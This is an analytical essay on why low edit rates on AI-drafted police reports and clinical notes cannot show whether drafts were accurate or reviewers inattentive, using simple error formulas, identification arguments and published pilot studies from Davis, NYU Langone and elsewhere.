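# Why low edit rates on AI drafts cannot distinguish accurate drafts from inattentive review

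## What an edit rate records and the two explanations for a low one

Draft One, a program made by the American company Axon Enterprise, writes first versions of police reports from audio of officers' encounters. The officer reviews the report, changes what needs changing and signs it. Doctors work in much the same way with programs that write up clinic visits or answer patients' messages. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, provides such a program to more than 25,000 clinicians and pharmacists, according to KFF Health News. A draft here is the text an AI system writes for a professional to review, change and sign. Organisations often track how much their staff change these drafts, a figure called the edit rate.

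A low edit rate has two obvious explanations. The drafts may have been accurate, leaving reviewers little to change, or the reviewers may have signed without reading closely and let any errors through. People who write about Draft One have interpreted the edits to its drafts both ways.

In 2025 Axon described a project to analyse the changes officers make to drafts. Its software compares each draft with the report the officer submits, strips out personal details, and summarises the officer's corrections, deletions and additions. Axon's *FAQ* on the project lists the benefit to customers as "Knowing how accurately Draft One is transcribing reports", which should help the company make the first version as accurate as possible. On this reading, an edit marks a place where the draft fell short, and a draft that the officer hardly touched presumably counts in Draft One's favour.

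In July 2025, after going through public records from police agencies that use Draft One, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, asked whether officers were "meaningfully editing and adding to the AI draft" or "reflexively rubber-stamping the drafts". EFF had some reason to ask, because Axon had told the police department in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that let officers, on at least three occasions, bypass the safeguards against submitting a draft unread. Axon treats the differences between a draft and the signed report as information about the draft, while EFF wants to use them as information about the officer.

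### From the recording to the signature

Draft One starts from body-camera audio, which the camera uploads when the officer stops recording. Other software transcribes the audio, and the officer can ask for a draft five minutes after the recording ends. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the officer selects the recordings, enters the incident type, the severity of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and picks a length from around 200 to 800 words. The officer may also type or dictate further details. The program does not use the video, so the draft omits anything that nobody said aloud or typed. Bracketed placeholders mark some of these gaps. The officer then edits the text with the transcript alongside, and types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail, made any necessary edits and believe it matches their recollection.

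Officers vary in what they can check a draft against. By default, a newly created user role in Axon's evidence system lets users read transcripts but not play the recordings. An officer with only that access can check the draft only against the transcript and their own memory. If the transcription software got a word wrong, the draft will match the transcript and both will be wrong.

In a clinic, the source for an AI draft is the conversation between clinician and patient. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. The program there drafts up to four parts of a visit note: the history of the present illness, the physical exam, the results, and the assessment and plan. Clinicians choose which parts to insert into the patient's record, edit them and sign.

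For patient messages, the source is what the patient wrote, and the clinician can start from the draft or from a blank reply. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* includes one draft and the reply that was sent, translated from Dutch. In this exchange about a stool sample after a norovirus infection, the draft advised waiting three weeks to send the sample, because the virus can remain in the stool that long. The clinician's reply opened with sympathy, advised waiting four weeks, and explained what might follow if the test value was high.

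The signature at the end shows that somebody claimed to have reviewed the document, but institutions tend to treat it as stronger evidence than that. The Boulder Police Department in Colorado acknowledges on its website that Draft One narratives can contain mistakes, but also says that review and approval by a human officer ensures accuracy. Utah now requires officers to certify that they checked an AI-written report, as EFF noted in December 2025. An officer can easily sign such a statement without reading the report, which is part of the reason organisations look to the edits for firmer evidence.

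### Two ways of counting

Some organisations count the share of drafts that reviewers change at all. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors who could edit AI-written answers to patients' questions changed 23.6% of them.

Other edit rates count words, using software that compares the draft with the signed text and marks every word the reviewer inserted, deleted or replaced. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a separate study by the Irvine group, compared 314 pairs of note sections this way and found 1,804 such operations, including 855 replacements, 556 insertions and 393 deletions. The share of words changed is the number of operations divided by the length of the text.

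An edit rate depends on whether the changes are divided by the length of the draft or the length of the finished text. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, used a software vendor's figure that divides by the number of words in the finished note. Axon lets police departments require officers to change a minimum percentage of the draft before submitting a report. If a doctor cuts a 200-word draft to 100 words and changes nothing else, the edit rate is 100% by the vendor's method and 50% as a percentage of the draft.

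An edit rate can also look high or low depending on whether it is the share of drafts changed or the share of words changed. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians changed about 85% of the drafts but only 9% of the words in the median note.

An edit rate also depends on what counts as a change. Axon counts moving words, deleting them, and replacing a placeholder with new text, but not merely removing a placeholder. A department can set the required minimum at 10, 20, 30 or 40% of words, and can either block a report that falls short or just warn the officer. If it blocks reports, its edit rate partly reflects the setting, because even an officer with a faultless draft has to change at least a tenth of it. An officer who has not checked any facts can meet the requirement by rearranging sentences.

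Any of these counts requires both the draft and the signed text, and until recently police departments that used Draft One had only the signed text. EFF found that the program did not keep the original draft after the officer copied it into the department's records system and closed the window. An Axon product manager said in a roundtable discussion that this was "by design", since the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what happened to the text in between.

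California has since passed a law, SB 524, that requires departments to preserve the original AI draft. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Police1, a news site for law enforcement. The Axon guide of May 2026 accordingly describes a setting, due for release in December 2025, that saves the draft from before the officer began editing, but no later versions. The setting is off by default and available only to American agencies. Departments that switch it on can compare the original draft with the final text.

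### What the count is evidence of

A department that turns on edit tracking and counts carefully will have a sound figure for what its officers did to the drafts. Whether that figure also measures the accuracy of the drafts or the attention of the officers is a question of construct validity, meaning whether a measurement captures what it is taken to measure. Similarly, a restaurant owner may have an exact count of the plates that diners send back. A low count may mean that the cooking is good, that diners did not notice the chicken was underdone, or that they noticed and did not want a fuss, and counting more carefully will not help the owner decide which.

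An edit rate records whether reviewers changed the wording of drafts. It does not measure whether the drafts describe events accurately or whether staff read them carefully, so either conclusion requires a further assumption. Inferring accuracy from a low edit rate assumes that reviewers notice most errors and fix the ones they notice. Inferring inattention assumes that the drafts contained enough errors for a careful reader to have changed more.

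The two explanations are easy to confuse. Taylor and colleagues call the percentage of each note that physicians edited a secondary indicator of note quality. Later in the discussion, they propose watching for notes with heavy edits, or none, to spot changes in physicians' vigilance. A June 2026 commentary in Medical Economics went further and presented the Davis figures as a direct record of fading attention. The figures do not establish that, because attentive physicians with good drafts could have produced the same ones.

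The commentary does give a serious reason why attention might fade. The more reliable a program is, the more its users trust it and the less closely they check each note. This is automation bias, and the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care has warned clinicians about it in programs that draft visit notes. If the argument is right, both explanations for a low edit rate can be true at once, because better drafts leave less to change and also make readers less likely to notice the remaining errors. Inattentive review here means signing a draft without the reading or checking needed to find errors, whatever the cause. It includes the doctor who is hurried, the doctor who trusts the program, and the officer who reads every sentence for fluency but checks none of them against the recording.

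The harm that worries people is the retained error, an error in the draft that remains in the signed document. One AI-written answer in *Editing with AI* included an instruction to fast for six hours before cataract surgery. A doctor in the study flagged this as inaccurate because the surgery is typically done under local anaesthesia and two hours of fasting is enough. Had the doctor sent the answer unchanged, the six hours would have become a retained error, and comparing the draft with the sent answer would have shown no edits, just as it would if the answer had been correct.

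The edits clinicians do make are also hard to interpret, because many of them correct nothing. Of the 30 clinicians whom Guo and colleagues interviewed, 17 mentioned editing to protect the accuracy of the record, 26 mentioned making notes sound professional or easier to review, and 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary needs. These figures count the clinicians who raised each reason, so they do not show how many edits each reason produced. In the group's comparison of texts, one clinician shortened "right arm" to "R arm" and another changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg. A word count does not reflect that the dose matters more than the abbreviation. Guo and colleagues report that their comparison could not determine why a clinician made a given edit, and that they did not check whether the finished notes were correct.

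*Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of hospital-stay summaries, tries to separate edits that most clinicians would make to the same draft from edits that reflect personal preference. This requires judging each edit against the patient's records. The distinction also matters in policing, where Axon is building a way for Draft One to learn each agency's style and formatting preferences, with the stated aim of reducing manual edits. If that works, edit rates will fall even in departments where the facts in the drafts are no more reliable than before.

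### Flaws that reviewers notice and leave

A reviewer may also read the draft carefully, notice a problem and decide the draft is good enough anyway. Neither Axon's interpretation nor EFF's includes this possibility.

*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes three physicians who reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content on average. They also rated the drafts on a scale where 5 meant as good as their own writing. Their average ratings ranged from 4.28 to 5.31, which the paper attributes to differences in how much AI-written text each physician would tolerate. Three physicians are too few to show that tolerance, rather than closer reading, explains the range. Still, the physician whose ratings averaged 4.28 considered the drafts somewhat worse than their own writing, and the 8.3% average suggests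 that most of the text went unchanged anyway.

Leaving small faults unedited can be good judgement. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians oversaw g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients and drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. They felt there was no clinically significant reason to edit the system's message in 55% of scenarios, similar to the 58.3% for messages by human primary care physicians. A message with no clinically significant reason for an edit may be faultless, or it may have faults too small to matter. Many edits also seem to have achieved little. An independent panel compared edited notes with unedited ones and found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care.

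Reviewers differ, though, in which flaws they think are worth fixing. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) grouped 207 clinicians by how they edited. Most made moderate changes, 28 rewrote heavily, and four left their drafts almost unchanged in every section. Those four may have had unusually good drafts, stopped reading, or read every line and found nothing worth fixing. The reason matters because a flaw that a reviewer chooses to leave can still be an error. A doctor who notices "due to diabetes" where the evidence supports only "likely due to diabetes" and leaves it has signed an overstatement despite reading attentively, so telling that doctor to read more carefully would not change the next note.

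## Why many different situations produce the same edit rate

A reviewer who notices an overstatement and leaves it adds nothing to the edit rate, and neither does one who never opens the draft. A reviewer who tidies the prose without checking any facts raises the edit rate. Simple arithmetic can show how much these cases can weaken the link between the edit rate and the quality of the signed documents.

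Here the edit rate, E, is the share of drafts that reviewers change at all, and it depends on three quantities. The draft error share, p, is the share of drafts that contain at least one error needing correction. The correction rate, d, is the share of those flawed drafts whose errors the reviewer corrects before signing. Other edits, s, is the share of drafts with no corrected errors that the reviewer changes for style, length or preference.

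Take 1,000 drafts with p at 20%, d at 75% and s at 10%. Errors occur in 200 of them. Reviewers correct 150, and those 150 count as edited. In the other 850 drafts nobody corrected an error, because 800 had none and 50 had one that got through. Reviewers change a tenth of the 850, or 85 drafts, for other reasons. That makes 235 edited drafts, an edit rate of 23.5%. In symbols:

E = pd + s(1 − pd)

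The 50 flawed drafts that nobody corrected become signed documents with a retained error. The share of signed documents with one, R, is 5% here, and in general:

R = p(1 − d)

A few of those 50 documents will have been edited, since a reviewer can shorten a paragraph and leave a wrong dose in it.

For simplicity, the formulas assume that a reviewer corrects either all the errors in a flawed draft or none of them, and that reviewers add no errors of their own. Neither assumption makes the edit rate look worse than it is. A reviewer who fixes one of two errors produces an edited draft that still contains an error.

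### Three clinics at 15%

Suppose three clinics each report that their doctors changed 15% of drafts.

| | Drafts with an error (p) | Flawed drafts corrected (d) | Other edits (s) | Edit rate (E) | Signed documents with a retained error (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 15% | 100% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Clinic B | 60% | 25% | 0% | 15% | 45% |
| Clinic C | 30% | 0% | 15% | 15% | 30% |

Clinic A has fairly good drafts and doctors who catch every error. Clinic B has poor drafts, and its doctors correct one flawed draft in four, so nearly half of its signed notes contain an error. At Clinic C, the doctors correct no errors, and every edit changes only the wording.

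If nobody makes edits for style, E is p times d, so an edit rate of 15% fits any pair of values whose product is 15%. The share of drafts with an error could be anything from 15% to 100%, and the share of signed documents that retain an error could be anything from 0% to 85%. If doctors also make style edits, the share of signed documents with an error could be as high as 100%. For example, a clinic would also report a 15% edit rate if every draft had an error and doctors fixed none of the errors but edited 15% of the notes for style.

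The share of words changed, which many health systems measure, has the same problem. It depends on how many errors the draft contained, what fraction of them reviewers fixed, and how much they reworded for style.

### Why more drafts do not help

If a clinic counts 100 drafts and finds 15 edited, its true edit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%. If it counts 10,000 and finds 1,500 edited, the range narrows to about 14.3% to 15.7%. Counting more drafts makes the estimate of E more precise, but it cannot show whether the clinic resembles A, B or C, because all three have an edit rate of exactly 15%.

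Economists call this an identification problem. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, separates it from statistical imprecision, which comes from having only a sample. Identification problems "persist when sample size grows without bound". Manski's solution is to add assumptions to the data, but weak assumptions usually give a range instead of a single figure. The range of 0 to 85% above, for example, rests on the one assumption that nobody edits for style, and it is too wide to be of much use.

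The same multiplication occurs in wildlife surveys. If an ecologist visits each of 200 ponds once and records where they saw frogs, the share of ponds with a sighting is the share that have frogs multiplied by the chance of spotting frogs that are there. *Revisiting resource selection probability functions and single-visit methods* (2015) describes the conditions for separating the two. An analyst who already knows one can calculate the other. Otherwise, the analyst must assume a mathematical form for at least one and have a factor that affects only one, and even then estimation from a single survey is extremely difficult. Visiting the same ponds again is more dependable. The equivalent for signed documents is an independent error audit, in which someone else checks what the reviewer signed.

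### Counting only the corrections

An organisation might try to make its edit rate more informative by excluding the many edits that correct nothing. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* compared 71,173 pairs of note sections and found that clinicians cut the number of lay medical terms by 28% and the number of clinical terms by 29%. Only about 1.2% of the deleted lay terms were replaced with a clinical equivalent, such as "hypertension" for "high blood pressure". The researchers conclude that most of the editing was condensing and reorganising, but their method matched terms against a dictionary, so it could not detect whether a deleted passage was false.

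Edits are also hard to sort by purpose. *Actionable Feedback*, which draws on 30,000 patient encounters documented with a commercial program, estimates that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one edit that the program's inputs did not support. For example, a clinician might add a laboratory result that the program never received. This improves the note, but the program made no mistake with the information it had. Whether the missing result counts as an error in the draft depends on the reference standard, meaning the evidence and rules the organisation uses to judge a document.

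If an organisation did all this sorting perfectly, it would remove s from the formula. Clinic C would then stand out because its correction rate would be zero, but Clinics A and B would both still report 15%. The remaining rate is pd, and the sorting does not separate p from d.

### Falling edit rates

A trend looks more promising because it compares an organisation with itself. Suppose a hospital's edit rate falls from 30% in January to 15% in June. In January, 40% of drafts had an error, doctors corrected 75% of those, and nobody edited for style, so 10% of signed notes still had an error.

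The hospital's chart would show the edit rate halving in either of two cases. If the program improved and now makes errors in 20% of drafts, while the doctors check as well as before, the share of notes with retained errors falls from 10% to 5%. If the program stayed the same and the doctors now correct 37.5% of flawed drafts, half the previous rate, that share rises to 25%.

The edit rate can also halve with no change in errors or checking, for example if Draft One learns an agency's style. If officers kept correcting errors in 10% of drafts, a fall in s from about 22% to about 6% would lower the edit rate from 30% to 15%.

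In *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026) followed the introduction of Abridge's note-drafting program across a large American health network. Physicians accepted roughly 80 to 90% of the AI-written text unchanged. As they gained experience, they accepted a larger share and rated the notes modestly higher. The economists regard this as consistent with learning, in which physicians adapt their visits to the program and treat it as a partner. That is plausible, since a physician who gets used to saying examination findings aloud will get fuller drafts, but the same trend would appear if physicians had come to read less closely. The higher ratings don't distinguish between these explanations, because a physician who hasn't checked a note will have noticed few errors to complain about. Time spent on notes also fell sharply, but good drafts and quick reading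 both save time.

In *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues (2026) studied 27 junior doctors at the eye clinic of Freiburg's university hospital in Germany. Eleven used a program that suggested text for the end of discharge letters, and the other 16 served as a comparison group. Senior doctors reviewed every letter and sent it back until they were satisfied. The average number of review rounds per letter fell from 1.36 to 1.26 among the doctors using the program and from 1.27 to 1.23 among the others, and the difference between the two trends was not statistically significant. Heilmeyer and colleagues conclude that the program saved time without harming documentation under the usual supervision.

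Review rounds are a reasonable measure of how much work the senior doctors had to do. But they have the same weakness as an edit rate when used to judge the letters, because fewer returned letters can mean better letters or more lenient seniors. The comparison group would show if seniors had become more lenient with all letters, but not if they were more lenient with the AI-assisted letters in particular, perhaps because those read more smoothly. The junior doctors also chose whether to use the program.

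### Bringing in a test score

People who defend a low edit rate often point out that the drafts did well in testing. This is a sensible kind of argument because testing gives an estimate of p that doesn't depend on the edit rate. If nobody edits for style, we can then calculate d as E divided by p, and R as p minus E. Suppose that tests found errors in 16% of drafts and that doctors now edit 15% of all drafts. Then the doctors are correcting 94% of flawed drafts, and only 1% of signed notes retain an error.

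All of that depends on the 16% error rate holding for the drafts the doctors actually receive. If 40% of those drafts contain errors, the same edit rate means that doctors correct 37.5% of the flawed drafts and that a quarter of the signed notes contain an error.

Many tests don't measure p. Aslim and colleagues describe how Abridge evaluates a new version of its program before release. Licensed clinicians compare its notes with those of the current version without knowing which is which. A good result shows that the new version is better than the current one, but not how many of its notes contain an error. The company also reports that its safeguards detect 97% of fabricated statements in an internal benchmark and that its speech recognition picks up 97% of medical terms. Neither figure is the share of notes with an error. At 97% recall, the speech recognition misses about one term on average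 in a visit with 30 medical terms, and only some of those misses will matter in the finished note.

Performance also varies with the kind of visit. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes*, a news report on an evaluation that used five scenarios, gives scores out of 50 for notes by people and by AI programs. In one scenario, people averaged 43.8 and the programs 20.3. In a chest-pain visit where doctor and patient wore masks, people averaged 42.2 and the programs 34.8. In two other scenarios, the difference was not statistically significant. An average over all five would badly mislead a hospital whose patients resemble the hardest scenario. Taylor and colleagues note that a tool's performance may also drift over time, so a value of p from last year's pilot can be out of date. An organisation that wants to use p in the formula needs to estimate it by auditing its own current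 drafts.

### Comparing reviewers

Clinicians differ widely in how much they edit. In the pilot at Davis, Taylor and colleagues found that the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. The 1.9% average alone doesn't show that the physician wasn't reading.

But the two physicians were editing different drafts. Each doctor reviews notes of their own visits, and some visits are harder to write up than others. In the Davis data, ear, nose and throat specialists changed 34.4% of the words in the median note, against 8.3% for family doctors, although the specialists' figure comes from only 21 notes. Researchers at Irvine found no statistically significant difference in editing between broad specialty groups, so specialty may matter less than it appears to in the Davis data. Doctors within a specialty also have different patients and ways of talking,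 and any of these differences could change p.

Random assignment removes this objection, because every reviewer then gets the same mix of drafts on average and p is the same for all of them. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* summarises a study of 5.5 million chest X-rays from the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. At any given place and time, patients' X-rays went to radiologists nearly at random. The researchers could therefore learn about the radiologists from differences in how often they diagnosed pneumonia, and they found substantial differences in skill. Visit notes and police reports aren't assigned at random, since the person who was there reviews the draft. Random assignment is more promising for a shared inbox of patient messages, provided that staff can't pick the easy ones.

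When drafts are assigned to reviewers at random and nobody edits for style, a difference in edit rates allows a strong inference about missed errors. Suppose Ann edits 5% of her drafts and Ben edits 30% of his. Every draft Ben edited had an error in it, so at least 30% of his drafts were flawed. Ann's drafts came from the same pool, so at least 30% of hers were flawed too. Since she edited only 5%, she corrected at most one in six of her flawed drafts, and at least 25% of the documents she signed still contain an error.

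This is a lower bound because Ben may have missed errors too. If he caught only half of the flawed drafts, then p is 60%, and Ann caught one in twelve. The comparison shows that Ben's correction rate is six times Ann's, but not what share of the flawed drafts either of them caught. Ben's signed documents could all be free of errors, or up to 70% of them could contain one.

Style edits can invalidate the inference. Suppose 5% of drafts contain an error. Ann corrects every error and changes nothing else, so she edits 5% of her drafts. Ben corrects no errors but edits 30% of his drafts to shorten the paragraphs. The edit rates are again 5% and 30%, and the assignment is still random, but now the reviewer with the lower edit rate is the one who catches the errors.

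The bound still holds if both reviewers make style edits at the same rate. If that rate is 3%, removing the style edits leaves corrections in about 2% of Ann's drafts and 28% of Ben's, which makes her look worse than before. The inference fails when the reviewer with the higher edit rate also makes more style edits. Clinicians' average edits ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words, so an organisation would be unwise to assume that its reviewers make style edits at the same rate.

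### Why better drafts may get less checking

So far p and d have varied independently, as if improving the program had no effect on how reviewers work. Automation bias would make them move together, and so would a reasonable wish to save time.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) considers a reviewer who wants to minimize the total time spent on a draft, including the time somebody later spends on any error the reviewer missed. The longer the reviewer checks, the smaller the chance that the draft still contains an error, so each further minute of checking is worth less. The reviewer stops once that chance falls to a certain level, which depends on how long errors take to find and how long a missed one takes to deal with later, but not on how many errors the drafts had to begin with.

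In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to sort out if it gets through. The stopping level is 5 divided by (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. If the reviewer stops at that level, about 0.85% of the signed documents contain an error, whether the program makes errors in 20% of drafts or in 2%. At 20%, the reviewer corrects 96% of flawed drafts, and with no style edits the edit rate is about 19%. At 2%, the reviewer corrects 58% and the edit rate is about 1.2%. The tenfold drop in flawed drafts saves the reviewer time but makes the signed documents no more accurate. They improve only when fewer than 0.85% of drafts have an error, and by then the reviewer has sensibly stopped checking.

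That reviewer knows how often the program makes errors. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are misses more of them. If 20% of drafts contain errors but the reviewer believes only 2% do, about 8.5% of signed documents retain an error, and the edit rate drops from 19% to about 11.5%. Someone who saw only the lower edit rate might conclude that the drafts had become more accurate.

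Lijo tested how false confidence affects AI reviewers that check AI-written briefs against American companies' financial filings. When told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief than when told the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The results only partly matched the theory, which predicts that the reviewer will adjust its checking gradually, because it tended to check either everything or nothing. The experiment used a single AI model with explicit instructions about costs, so it is weak evidence about doctors and police officers.

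There is some evidence that people put less effort into reviewing the output of a better AI. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations that some of them received. According to the abstract published by the Innovation Growth Lab, recruiters with the worse AI put in more effort, spent more time on each résumé and judged the applications more accurately than those with the better AI. The recruiters were weighing recommendations rather than correcting text, but the temptation to rely on the AI is much the same.

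In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another recalled that finding a citation to an article that didn't exist had made them start checking again. If that is typical, reviewers check more after they notice an error and less after a run of good drafts. In a follow-up experiment, 36 people worked with an AI programming assistant that sometimes produced faulty code. They readily spotted faults that caused a visible failure, but often missed the others while feeling confident. This suggests another way for d to fall as drafts improve. If a better program eliminates the obvious errors first, the remaining errors are harder to spot, and an equally diligent reviewer will catch a smaller share of them.

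Rarity alone may also make errors harder to catch. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which American undergraduates sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those on average, and the share they missed fell as cancerous cells became more common. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have also found it in radiology and airport baggage screening. Sorting images is very different from reading a clinic note, so the 51.1% figure is not an estimate of the share of errors that reviewers miss in drafts.

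The correction rate falls as errors become rarer, which is still a problem for anyone who plans to measure it once and reuse it. In Lijo's example, a hospital finds that its doctors correct 96% of flawed drafts, then installs a program with a tenth of the errors. The hospital would be wrong to keep using 96%, because the rate would now be 58% even though no doctor had become careless.

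## What pilots found when they counted both edits and errors

An organisation has to look for errors as well as count edits to know what its edit rate means. Few published studies of AI drafts do both, and most of those are small, but they show which combinations of editing and error occur when doctors review the drafts.

The pilot at the University of California, Davis, covered the most documents. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used an AI program to draft 7,545 visit notes. Taylor and colleagues asked each physician to assess 20 of their own drafts, ten on each of two days, with a short online survey. Most assessed fewer than 20 despite reminders, and the group assessed 356 in total.

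In the survey, the physician reported whether the draft left out something they would have included, contained something made up, misused something somebody really said, or might lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group. The physician then rated the harm each error could do if left uncorrected, from 0 for negligible to 5 for serious and imminent. An irrelevant remark about a patient's ability to use a computer received a 1. An instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, received a 4. A draft that wrongly told the patient to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, received a 5.

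About 32% of the 356 drafts had at least one error rated 1 or higher, and 19 drafts (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5. Omissions were the most common kind of error, found in 18% of drafts, followed by made-up content in 11.5%.

Because of technical problems, the program's vendor could supply edit figures for only 960 individual notes. The 9% median for words changed comes from those notes, 143 of which (14.9%) physicians left unchanged.

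### How many flawed notes could have gone out unedited

A hospital's safety committee would want to know how many of the seriously flawed drafts went unedited. Each of those drafts leaves a serious error in the signed note, so their number would give a minimum for retained errors. Taylor and colleagues published separate totals for seriously flawed drafts and unedited drafts, and almost any amount of overlap is consistent with those totals.

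If both percentages held for the same 1,000 notes, 53 drafts would have had a serious error and physicians would have left 149 drafts unedited. The table shows three ways these two groups could overlap. The middle column assumes that physicians are as likely to leave a draft unedited when it has a serious error as when it doesn't.

| Notes per 1,000 | No overlap | Overlap by chance | Greatest overlap |
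|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error, unedited | 0 | 8 | 53 |
| Serious error, edited | 53 | 45 | 0 |
| No serious error, unedited | 149 | 141 | 96 |
| No serious error, edited | 798 | 806 | 851 |

All three columns fit the published totals. In the first, physicians edited every seriously flawed draft, though not necessarily the sentence with the error. In the last, they signed all 53 unedited. Across the pilot's 7,545 notes, the number of seriously flawed drafts that physicians signed unedited could be anything from none to about 400.

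The middle column implies about 60 such notes. That estimate could easily be too high, because physicians edit partly to remove errors and so should be less likely to leave a flawed draft alone. It could also be too low, because a physician in a hurry may say little aloud, which gives the program less to work with, and then have no time to read the draft.

Omissions make the higher figures more plausible. Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *AI Scribe Safety* that omissions are hard to detect because a note does not show what is missing from it. They add that after a note is signed, the next clinician may never learn that the patient mentioned breathlessness if the draft left it out, and a wrong dose may reappear in the next medication list.

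If the committee also counts milder errors, 320 of the 1,000 drafts are flawed. Anywhere from none to all of the 149 unedited drafts could be among them. At least 171 flawed drafts must therefore have been edited, but the physician may not have fixed the error.

The two percentages may not hold for the same notes. Family doctors and internists wrote 97% of the notes with an edit figure but only 83% of the notes that physicians assessed, and the edit figures include no notes from dermatology or obstetrics. The 356 assessed notes may also have had more careful review than the rest, because physicians were looking for errors in them and would probably correct any they had just listed in the survey. The physicians' assessments are also a weak standard, since they were judging drafts of their own visits, and a physician who overlooks an error while editing may well overlook it in the survey.

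Matching the two sets of notes would not have helped much. If the 960 notes had been a random eighth of the total, about 45 of the assessed notes would have had an edit figure, and only two or three of those would have contained a serious error.

Physicians changed 85% of drafts but reported errors in only 32%. If those percentages apply to the same notes, physicians changed at least 53% of all drafts without reporting an error in them. With that much other editing, the edit rate could be 85% whether physicians corrected every error or none.

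Taylor and colleagues, who treat the share of words changed as a sign of both note quality and vigilance, are now studying how well vendor figures like this one correlate with physicians' own ratings of the notes. A strong correlation would be hard to interpret because the same physician produces both numbers. A physician who skims will change little and report few errors, while a careful colleague will do more of both, so the two measures could agree closely even if the physicians' drafts were equally flawed.

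### Fewer edits and more invented content

A study at NYU Langone Health in New York, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), avoided this problem by having one group edit the documents and another judge them. It examined the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during a patient's stay. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, describe the discharge summary as the main way to inform the people who care for the patient next, including primary care physicians. Those readers were usually not there for the stay, so they are badly placed to notice a mistake.

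Small and colleagues took 100 hospital stays of four to eight days from December 2023. The hospital's physicians had already written a hospital course for each, and an AI tool in the records software wrote a second one from the patient's notes. Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) then edited both versions. For each patient, the resident had ten minutes to read the records and three minutes per version to make it complete, concise, cohesive and free of invented or wrong statements. The residents saw the versions in random order, without being told which one the AI had written.

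Eight senior physicians then compared the edited versions in pairs, also without being told which had started as an AI draft. Two of them rated each pair, for a total of 200 comparisons.

On average, the residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. These edit rates are the number of characters changed divided by the length of the original or edited version, whichever was longer. Small and colleagues conclude from the lower rate that the AI versions were of higher quality.

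The senior physicians' ratings only partly support that. They found the edited AI versions more complete, by an average of 3 points on a scale from −10 to 10, where 5 meant the AI version was slightly better. But they judged that the edited physician version had less invented or wrong content in 52 comparisons, while the edited AI version had less in 19. They saw no difference in the other 129. They rated 43 of those 52 physician versions only "slightly" better. The two sets did not differ significantly in concision, cohesion or the combined score.

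The residents edited the AI versions less, but the edited AI versions contained more invented content. A hospital that used the edit rate as a quality score would have correctly rated the AI versions as more complete but wrongly rated them as more accurate. The residents added 82% more characters to the physicians' versions than to the AI versions, and the senior physicians still found the physicians' versions less complete.

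Part of the difference in edit rates comes from draft length. The AI drafts averaged 282 words and the physicians' originals 226, so the same amount of typing makes up a smaller share of an AI draft. The residents changed an average of 617 characters in the AI drafts and 782 in the physicians' originals, a difference that was not statistically significant.

William Small, the lead author, thinks that AI can "convince clinicians that what it is putting in front of you is correct", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. This may well have happened to the residents. They did not know which version came from the AI, so any false confidence must have come from how the text read, unless they recognised the AI's style, which Small and colleagues accept is possible.

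The study cannot show whether the residents checked the AI text less carefully, because the senior physicians rated only the edited versions and nobody counted the false statements in the drafts beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the AI drafts and 15% of the physicians' originals contained something false, and that the residents corrected half of each. After editing, 15% of the AI versions and 7.5% of the others would still contain something false. The result would be the same if 20% of both sets contained something false and the residents corrected 25% of the flawed AI drafts but 62.5% of the flawed originals. The residents checked the AI text less carefully only in the second case. Small and colleagues list automation bias as one possible cause, along with the prompt, the way the tool processed the notes, and the study design.

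Small and colleagues say the three-minute limit may also have inflated the number of errors that got through. Reading 282 words takes more than a minute, which left the residents less than two minutes to compare the draft with what they remembered of the records and make changes. The study did not assess how much harm the invented content could do. In discussions afterwards, the senior physicians attributed much of it to awkward wording and events in the wrong order.

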